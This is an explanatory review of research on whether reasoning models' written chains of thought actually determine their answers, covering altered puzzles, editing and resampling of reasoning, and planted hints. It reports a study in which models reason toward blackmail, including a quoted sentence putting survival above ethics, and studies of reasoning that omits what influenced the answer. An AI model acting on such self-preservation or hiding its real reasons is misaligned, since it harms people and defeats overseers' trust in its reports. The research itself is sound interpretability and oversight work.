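In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, the rabbits breed so that each month's total is the sum of the previous two. One puzzle makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily", and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers.

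For four of the models, the researchers could compare the same network with thinking mode off and on. The percentages below are plain accuracy.

| Model | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on | AIME problems, thinking off | AIME problems, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
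| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Thinking mode roughly halved the Qwen models' scores on the puzzles and made no difference to Gemini's. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, even with thinking off, so the table compares short reasoning with long, trained reasoning.

The puzzle scores are more trustworthy than the mathematics scores. Jang and colleagues print six of the altered mathematics problems with solutions, and two of the answers are wrong. One of those two problems is to find every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would have lost the mark.

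The models may have failed simply because they missed the changed condition. To check this, the researchers had another model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt contained part of the correct solution. With thinking on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's attempts at the puzzles passed, compared with 84% with thinking off. Yet only 38% of the passing attempts with thinking on ended in the right answer. The standard was loose, since a single step similar to one in the correct solution was enough, but the model still seems to have often begun with a correct approach and then abandoned it.

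A second measurement supports this. The researchers compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and measured the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original solution. Accuracy barely changed until this share reached about 40%, then fell steeply. In the reasoning models' wrong attempts, the share grew as the text went on.

When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The changes often made a problem simpler, so a short attempt was enough for the altered version but not for the original. Reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, however, because OpenAI's o4-mini mostly did better on the altered mathematics problems at higher effort settings.

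Input distrust is also not always a failure to deliberate. Users do make typing errors, and a model that mistakes an odd condition for one may be pursuing the goal of helping the user while holding a false belief about what the user wants. Jang and colleagues tested this by adding a note that the problem contained no errors and that the model must follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the note's wording. Mistakenly assuming a typing error therefore seems to explain some of the failures, but most remained with the note added.

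### Phantom recall

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning models. The study tested 11 models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and on 149 variants written for the study. The models solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest, at 59.7%, while GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%, compared with 48.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4%, compared with 46.3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

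The researchers label these pairs "thinking" and "non-thinking", but each pair consists of two different models, so the same-network comparisons in ReasoningTrap are better evidence about reasoning itself. In the Claude pair, the newer model's net gain of 12 variants also combines 37 that only it solved with 25 that only the older model solved.

In one variant, models gave reasoning that looked sound but led to the wrong answer. In the original puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle, each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the solver has to find the chance that two of them meet. Each ant has two choices, so there are eight equally likely combinations. The ants avoid one another only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, so the chance of a collision is 6/8, or 3/4. In the variant, every ant picks the clockwise direction, so the chance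 is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4 and gave the full calculation. Every step was correct for the original puzzle, so this is a good example of a chain of reasoning that is itself a habit. One model wrote that it was taking "randomly pick the clockwise direction" to mean "randomly pick a direction". The phrase is strange, and a person might well read it the same way.

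In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual version it is three years, so the lions are dead and their room is safe. A model still chose the lions, on the grounds that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to hurt him. The model probably reached the familiar answer first and then wrote a false claim to support it, rather than working from the facts to an answer.

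Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, with instructions to read the problem twice, work step by step, check the result, and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose in all five open-weight models, but only by 4.7 to 10.1 points. A ban on memorised solutions can't help much if the model doesn't identify its solution as memorised. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the accepted explanation is that the dog is bald.

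### Mental sets

Psychologists were studying this kind of error in people long before language models existed. A mental set, or Einstellung, is the tendency to keep using a method that has worked before when a better one is available. In Abraham Luchins's experiments, people who had learned a roundabout way of measuring water with jugs kept using it on problems that had a much shorter solution.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, adapted an existing test for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Some problems had a shortcut, as in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel and leave only 5 + 9, while others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, had none. The models saw six problems of each kind, with the shortcut problems either first or last. Their correct solutions took one step when they answered directly and three with chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers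 regard the extra steps as a mental set.

The results don't really support that. A mental set comes from earlier problems, so the order of the problems should have affected the number of steps, but it didn't. The models more likely wrote extra steps because the prompt asked for them. The accuracy figures aren't useful evidence either, because three of the twelve official answers are wrong. For instance, the key gives 15 for 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, where the answer is 19. A solver who made no mistakes would score five out of six on the problems without a shortcut and four out of six on those with one, which are the scores GPT-4o got with chain-of-thought prompting.

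### Newer models

The failure rates in ReasoningTrap and *PHANTOM RECALL* come from models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so they shouldn't be quoted as rates for today's models, but this type of error has persisted. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking usually makes sense for a short trip, but here the car needs to get there too. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type. *MedEinst* (2026) found a similar problem with medical cases that look typical of one illness but contain details that point to another. Larger models were no better at resisting the typical diagnosis, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were highly accurate on ordinary cases but often gave the typical diagnosis for the altered ones.

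*TuringSpace* (November 2026) bears most directly on what the reasoning does. It tested open-weight reasoning models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution in its reasoning and then rejected it. In 89% of these, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. Deliberation requires a model to choose the right option as well as list it. However, these 36 attempts are selected failures, so the figure doesn't show how often reasoning corrects a wrong first belief.

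### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Puzzles with one right answer give little idea of how well a model pursues a goal over many steps. The measure of goal-directedness by Everitt and colleagues was designed for that. Written out, it is

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it used its skills fully. Suppose that the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choice gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's skills would give 19 cm, and the model actually gets 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (19 − 15) = 0.5.

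To estimate R* for this task, the researchers recorded each model's errors when it only had to measure blocks. They then simulated 10,000 rounds of tower building, in which a program added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and the models' ranking changed little from task to task. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks, which helps explain why most of them estimated heights less accurately there. In one published example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

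Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, and its performance dropped. This looks a little like devaluation, because it lowers the outcome's stated value. But the statement applied to the whole task, so it may only have reduced the model's effort in general, and the tower task has no control like the rats' free pellets to rule that out.

### A key with no door

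In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a simple grid maze to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before moving. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the layout of the task rather than recognising a familiar grid.

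In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It reached the goal in nearly all of them. So the model's behaviour mostly followed the change, but the remaining pickups resemble the pressing that Dickinson saw in rats even after they had turned against the food. Arghal and colleagues suspect that these pickups come from training text in which keys mean progress in a game. Of the model's mistaken moves, 75% went towards the key, but a random wrong move would often have done so too.

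A model that makes a wrong move may be pursuing the goal with a wrong idea of where things are. To examine this, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It placed the model and the goal roughly where they were but was much less precise about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map produced by the probe. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on this map. Some of this agreement is chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good, but the result fits a model that acts on inaccurate beliefs.

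Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer sequences were easier to predict before the reasoning, when the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activity from the general layout towards the next step.

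These probes show that information about places and coming moves is present, but not that the model uses it to choose. The model's moves didn't change when the researchers replaced the activity at the probed points one layer at a time. They changed only when the researchers replaced it in all layers together, and then only at the text of the grid or just before the move. A sequence of coming moves could also be a learned route, so finding one in the network doesn't establish that the model compared it with other routes.

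### Reasoning about written rules

Some developers rely on written reasoning to make models follow rules. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to consult written safety policies in its chain of thought before it decides whether to answer a request, refuse it or give a safer reply. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models are harder to trick and refuse fewer harmless requests. The drop in refusals of harmless requests matters because a model that refused anything that sounded dangerous would refuse more of them. But better learned responses could also explain this drop. A model can quote a rule before every answer and still decide by the wording of the request, just as the models in the ant puzzle wrote out a calculation that belonged to a different problem.

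Several results would count as evidence that a model applies its rules flexibly:

- It follows a rule when the rule and the usual cues disagree. It explains how to kill a frozen computer process, for example, and refuses a politely worded request that the policy forbids.
- Its decisions change when the rule changes, and only in the cases that the change affects.
- Its decision changes when someone edits the rule quoted in its reasoning and leaves the request alone.

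The rule that changes should be harmless, such as a shop's policy on returning opened software. If a prompt tells a model to drop a serious safety rule and the model refuses, it may be doing what its developer wants, so the refusal wouldn't show whether the model was acting out of habit. The new rule should also be unusual, so that adjusting to it isn't itself a learned response.

### A devaluation test for a language model

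A cleaner test would create the habit from scratch, so that researchers know what the model has learned and how much training it has had. In a text game with invented objects, the model enters a red room or a green room and can pull a lever or wait. Pulling the lever earns a zep in the red room and a mork in the green room, each worth one point, and waiting earns nothing. Researchers would train some copies of the model briefly and others for a long time, with and without written reasoning, and then freeze the weights.

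A new prompt says that each zep takes away a point. It doesn't mention rooms or levers, so the model has to combine the new rule with what it learned in training. The model enters the red room, and the researchers record its first choice without showing it the result. A goal-directed model waits in the red room but still pulls the lever in the green one. If it stops pulling in both rooms, it may only have become cautious, like the model that was told its answer didn't matter. For half the copies of the model, the prompt should make morks lose their value instead.

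The test needs four further controls.

1. **Association.** In another set of copies, zeps arrive in the red room whatever the model does, and pulling the lever earns a mork. These copies should keep pulling after zeps lose their value. If they stop, a bad association with the room is enough to explain the result.
2. **Understanding.** In separate runs, researchers ask what the red lever produces and offer the model a free zep. A model that accepts the zep hasn't taken in the change, so its pulling says nothing about habit.
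3. **Direction.** In some copies, training should make waiting the strong response and the change should make pulling correct. Otherwise a model could pass by avoiding whatever the prompt describes as bad.
4. **Reasoning.** The same copies should answer with thinking off, with thinking on, and with meaningless filler as long as the reasoning. The filler separates the effect of what the text says from that of the extra computation.

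For the copies with long training, the results would point to different kinds of control.

| Thinking off | Thinking on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops pulling | Stops pulling | Goal-directed control that doesn't need written reasoning |
| Keeps pulling | Stops pulling | Reasoning overrides the habit, unless filler does the same |
| Stops pulling | Keeps pulling | Reasoning brings the trained response back, as it may have done in ReasoningTrap |
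| Keeps pulling | Keeps pulling | A habit that reasoning doesn't override |

It is uncertain whether anyone has run such a test on a language model. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests psychologists use with people, but did not try it on their models. The key with no door is the closest experiment described here, but the researchers had not trained the model to collect keys and did not compare its choices with and without reasoning.

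## Editing the written reasoning and watching the answer

If a model waits in the red room only when its thinking mode is on, something about thinking mode changed its choice, but comparing the two modes can't show which sentences in the reasoning were responsible. To find out, researchers edit the written reasoning, keep the question the same, and check whether the answer changes.

### The effect of a changed step

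Suppose a shop buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and 7 of the pencils are broken. Asked how many are usable, a model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 7 = 29", and answers 29. An experimenter goes back to the first step, changes 36 to 38, and lets the model continue from there. The effect of the change is

effect = P(29 | original step) − P(29 | changed step)

where P is the share of runs that end in 29. If, to invent some numbers, 96 of 100 runs end in 29 after the original step and 30 of 100 after the changed one, the effect is 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66.

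The answers the model gives instead also matter. The altered step leads to 38 − 7 = 31, so if most of the other 70 runs end in 31, the model has calculated with the number in the text. If they end in many different numbers, the edit may only have disrupted the calculation. An effect near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the step, or it may have processed the step and corrected the false claim that 3 × 12 is 38.

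### The 2023 experiments

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced most of the edits that researchers still use. They tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant, prompted to think step by step, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off partway and asked for the answer. In two others, a second model either put a mistake into one sentence or reworded the opening sentences, and the assistant wrote the rest of the reasoning. In a fourth, they replaced the whole chain of thought with dots.

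The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra room to calculate did not by itself explain the assistant's gains. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that the assistant was encoding information in its exact wording. The effect of cutting or corrupting the text depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

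Lanham and colleagues also checked how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On most tasks, from 13 billion parameters upwards, reasoning changed the answer less often as models got larger. They took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. But a larger model can also answer more of these questions in a single pass, so it depends less on reasoning. Their addition problems fit this explanation, since reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums. The finding therefore reflects how hard a problem is for a given model, and it doesn't imply that today's much larger models ignore their reasoning on problems that are hard for them.

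### An answer line at the end

In other experiments, researchers give the model a finished solution with one part corrupted, and they judge the most important part to be the one that harms the model's answers most when corrupted. Many of these solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so a model that goes wrong after researchers corrupt the end may only have copied a wrong number from that line.

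Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this possibility on GSM8K word problems by corrupting parts of written solutions, raising numbers by one and swapping operations such as plus and minus. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, answered 97% of 100 problems correctly with the solution intact, 98% with the first third corrupted, 97% with the middle corrupted, and only 21% with the last third corrupted. It got 6% right from the question alone, so it did need the text. The large drop seems to have come mostly from corrupting the answer line rather than the calculations before it. When Garcia removed that line from 300 solutions and left the other steps as they were, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points compared with 76 before.

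In another experiment, he varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Solution given to the model | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, correct answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong steps, correct answer line | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct steps, wrong answer line | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong steps, wrong answer line | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. The top two rows support this, since wrong steps barely lowered the models' accuracy when the answer line was correct. But the bottom two rows show that the models could use the steps. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. The steps made little difference in the top two rows because a correct answer line left almost no room for them to improve accuracy.

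The position of the stated answer also matters. A wrong answer at the end of the solution misled Qwen 2.5-7B in 59% of cases, while a wrong answer in a header above the question misled it in 2%. Models also follow a wrong answer when the solution is their own work. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final line 69% of the time after steps it had written itself, and 63% of the time after steps from the benchmark.

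The pattern reversed on a set of synthetic problems whose solutions define the important quantities early and never restate the answer. Corrupting the first third cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%. The part of the text that this procedure identifies as important therefore depends on where the solutions put the information the model needs.

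Rankings of reasoning steps that were obtained with small models, on solutions containing an answer line, therefore need to be reinterpreted. This problem affects Lanham and colleagues' test of inserted mistakes less, because their model wrote everything after the mistake, including any final statement of the answer. It affects tests that cut the reasoning short more, because they remove the end first. Garcia recommends that researchers measure how well the model does from the question alone, record where the answer appears, corrupt each part of the text in turn, and then repeat the test without the answer line.

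The problem shrinks in larger models. A wrong final line misled Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Not all small models have the problem either. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode lost no accuracy when Garcia corrupted the last third of ordinary solutions. His experiments also mostly test how a model reads a finished solution, and it may use its reasoning differently while writing. Qwen 2.5-3B was evidently working towards an answer as it wrote. When he stopped it after each step, it had the right answer 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three, and 56% at the end.

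### Text the model would not have written

Removing the answer line caused a different problem. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a sentence that ended "Let me verify this computation", and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. The model was responding to text unlike anything it would have produced, so the result isn't evidence that the missing line had been keeping the answers positive.

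The main weakness of editing is that the model's response may show how it handles strange input but little about what the edited step normally does. A competent model seldom writes "3 × 12 = 38" in the middle of careful work. When an editor inserts that line, the model may correct the error, copy it or continue incoherently.

Researchers can avoid this by resampling. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, delete the rest, and have the model write a new continuation, many times over. Every word is then one that the model might have written at that point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this method to measure the importance of single sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started afresh just before it. They discarded the fresh continuations whose first sentence meant much the same as the original, since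 these had not really removed anything. They then compared the final answers with a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

importance = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) ÷ q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a when the sentence is replaced, q(a) is its probability when the sentence stays, and the sum runs over all answers. The importance is zero if replacing the sentence doesn't change these probabilities. If the model is right 50% of the time when the sentence is replaced and 90% of the time when it stays, and its wrong answer is always the same, the importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51.

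In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially headed toward an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is written in binary as 110 rather than 0110. The share of continuations that ended correctly fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal first. It went on to get 419,430, worked out that this needs 19 binary digits, flagged the conflict with its earlier 20, checked its arithmetic, and explained that leading zeros don't count.

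The usual alternative, forced answering, does not detect the importance of sentence 13 at all. Deciding to convert a number doesn't supply the answer, so a model that has to answer immediately afterwards does no better. Across all the problems, forced answering ranked calculations as the most important sentences, while resampling ranked plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back, above calculations. Bogdan and colleagues explain that once the model has adopted a plan, the calculations that follow are largely predetermined, so it will produce them again if someone deletes them.

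This is some of the best evidence that written reasoning can direct what a model does next, but it is limited, coming mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 attempts at 10 mathematics problems. The researchers had to choose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because no sentence can have much effect on a problem the model always solves. The model's plans may therefore matter much less on routine problems. A model can also choose a plan without comparing the expected results of several. The decision to convert to decimal, for example, could be a well-learned response to a base-16 problem that has started to look doubtful.

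### Resampled and handwritten sentences compared

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI model can blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to expose his affair, and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into reasoning that was leading to blackmail. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's reasoning on other runs. For the resampled version, the model generated many possible next sentences and the researchers picked those with the intended meaning.

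The sentences from elsewhere had little effect on how often the models blackmailed. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some intended meanings, eliminated blackmail altogether. They were also more likely to affect the text that followed. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the resampled sentences had no apparent effect on the next stretch of text, compared with 24% to 28% of the others. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning hardly affected the decision.

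The comparison is somewhat uneven because a resampled sentence that expresses doubt may also include a reason specific to the situation, which a general handwritten sentence lacks. The larger effect of resampled sentences may therefore come from that reason as well as from their natural wording. Resampling also can't test text that the model would practically never write. If a model can't be made to write 38 for 3 × 12, researchers have to insert the number themselves to see what the model would do with it.

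### Steps that a model can do without

Models often restore what an experimenter removes. If someone deletes "36 − 7 = 29" from the pencil problem, the model may write it again two lines later, and the deletion will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the deleted idea stayed out of the rest of the text, and counted the attempts this took. They measured the effect on the answer only in the runs where the idea never returned.

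In the blackmail scenario, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took one to four attempts to remove. Removing them barely changed the decision, with importance scores of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about survival are rationalisations. That may be right, but the experiment removes a sentence and leaves any underlying tendency in place. A model's internal processing could lead it to favour its own survival, and the sentence could describe that preference correctly even if the preference affects the decision by another route.

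A model may also have used a step it didn't need. In a post about their work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways steps combine. In an "and" relation, the answer needs both steps, so corrupting either one spoils the result. For example, one step might give the number of pencils and another the number of broken ones. In an "or" relation, either step is enough by itself. Suppose the model follows "36 − 7 = 29" with the check "29 + 7 = 36". If someone corrupts the check, the subtraction still gives 29, so the check seems useless, but it could have rescued the answer if the subtraction had been wrong. Garcia's correct answer lines and correct steps are related in a similar way.

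Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, built a score that allows for this. They alter the numbers in a step slightly and record how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average of the two changes, ignoring whether they are up or down:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

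Altering the pencil check might lower the model's confidence in 29 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the subtraction is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when the subtraction is wrong. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. A test run only with the earlier steps intact would have found a drop of just 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is close to zero, with a cut-off of 0.005. On MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, which is another reason not to extend the 2023 finding on size to newer models. Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones, and some of the decorative steps were checks.

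These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning is useless. As with other forced answering, the model has to answer immediately after the step in question, so a plan that leads to the right answer thirty sentences later gets no credit. Steps near the end scored higher on average, perhaps partly because they are more likely to state the answer, as in Garcia's experiments.

The pruning results are stronger evidence of redundancy. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and had the model answer from the rest. It kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. This also rules out some of the "or" cases, where the answer needs either one of two steps, because removing both would have lowered accuracy. They then trained a smaller model on its own pruned reasoning.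 Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% and its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of a third, though the researchers report it as 66%. However, a model may still be able to answer from pruned reasoning even if some of the deleted steps led it to write the useful ones.

### Banning "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before going back over a step, and readers tend to take these words as a sign of reflection. Researchers can test whether the words matter by setting their probability to zero, so the model has to continue another way.

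Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned a list of such words, including "but", "maybe" and "check". On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, QwQ-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter and its accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%. That gain is two more correct answers out of 150 (30 problems, five runs each), so accuracy probably didn't change. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, got a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. Its replies were roughly 1,000 tokens shorter, and its accuracy hardly changed at any difficulty level.

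The ban did more harm on visual reasoning problems. On one set of them, EMMA-mini, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60% less and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

Banning the word also doesn't stop models from reflecting. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that models kept checking and revising their work in other words. Banning the markers did less harm than banning the same number of random words. In some tests it even raised accuracy, but the researchers had limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from replies that now finished within the limit. These experiments show that models don't need a particular vocabulary, but not whether they need to check their work.

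Some uses of "wait" look habitual and seem to be triggered by an earlier "wait". When Ding and colleagues inserted the word once into each of 100 responses that didn't contain it, the probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold over the next 20 positions.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced where models get the word "wait". They looked at 18 cases where the starting model didn't use it. In 17 of them, the word was still almost absent after reinforcement learning, although accuracy across the 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a set of mathematics problems and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was so low partly because of the prompt format. The word usually came from training on text that already contained it. In the open model OLMo-3, it became about a hundred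 times more frequent during a training stage that included written reasoning.

Kou and colleagues gave models a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and checked whether the next two sentences the model wrote contained "wait", "hmm" or a similar word. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these words distinguished faulty steps from correct ones more reliably, but the model also used them more readily whether or not there was an error. Its use of "wait" was partly a response to errors and partly a mannerism, so counting the word is a poor measure of how much a model deliberates.

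### Replacing the network's activity

Instead of changing the words, researchers can change what the network computes from them. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same question with and without reasoning. They then replaced its internal activity at the reasoning tokens with activity from the run without reasoning, and measured how much the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. The influence of the reasoning is

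influence = (D − C) ÷ (D + C)

where D is the damage from replacing activity at the reasoning and C is the damage from the control. Negative results count as zero. If D is 3 and C is 1, the influence is 0.5.

Four of the eight prompts in the main test scored zero: both factual questions, one arithmetic problem and one logic problem. Another logic problem had the highest score, 0.56. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers are often independent of the reasoning and that the model produces them through a "bypass circuit".

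Eight prompts on one very small model can't support a claim about language models in general, and the researchers did not identify a circuit. A zero also doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning had no influence. If D and C are both 4, the formula gives zero even though replacing the activity at the reasoning did serious damage. Something like this may have happened with two of the four prompts, where the control did a lot of damage. The zeros for factual questions are more believable, since a model that has memorized a fact doesn't need reasoning to produce it.

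### Training on the wrong reasoning

All these experiments change the reasoning of a model that has finished its training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) changed the reasoning in the training data instead. They trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example gave the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, had taken to find a path, followed by the path itself.

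A* adds the number of steps taken to reach a square to an estimate of the steps remaining, and explores the square with the lowest total first. The estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. For example, a square 5 steps from the start, with the goal 8 columns and 4 rows away, has a total of 5 + 12 = 17. Each line of the record gives a square, its step count and its estimate, so a program can check whether a record the model writes is a valid run of the algorithm, which is a stricter check than anyone can apply to ordinary reasoning in English.

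Models trained with correct search records found paths through mazes much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid record followed by a correct path. The researchers also trained models on records swapped between mazes, each describing a search through a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on kinds of maze absent from training. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without consistently making the records more valid, and the length of a record was only weakly related to how much searching the maze required.

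So in these models, intermediate text helped whether or not it described the right search. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) speculate that the tokens act as a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. They object to calling such text "thinking", but that objection doesn't apply to studies of how the text helps the model, such as the one by Bogdan and colleagues.

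The maze results carry over to large general models only in part. They refute the assumption that intermediate text must make sense to be useful. They also show that rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make the reasoning valid, which matters because developers train reasoning models in a similar way. But the maze models had no training on language, and for those trained on swapped records, nothing in training connected the contents of a record with the maze to be solved. They also wrote the path one move at a time, so they could still calculate step by step while giving the answer. A large model, before it is trained to reason, has already learned from many texts that what follows "36 − 7 =" depends on those numbers. In the base-16 problem, for example, the model's decision to convert to decimal led it to do the conversion, which led to the right answer. A large model could still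 write reasoning that has no bearing on its answer, but the maze experiments don't establish how often this happens.

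## Planted hints and reasons the model leaves out

To test whether a model's reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer, researchers add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Because they planted it, they know at least one thing that a full account of the answer would have to include. Editing the reasoning text can't reveal such omissions, because it only tests whether the answer depends on that text.

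### Reordered options and six kinds of hint

Turpin and colleagues popularized this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so the correct one always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for the new question and wrote an argument for it. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of reasoning tasks, and that the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

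Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Some hints were social, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others revealed the supposed answer in a data tag or in a snippet of grading code that accepts only "A".

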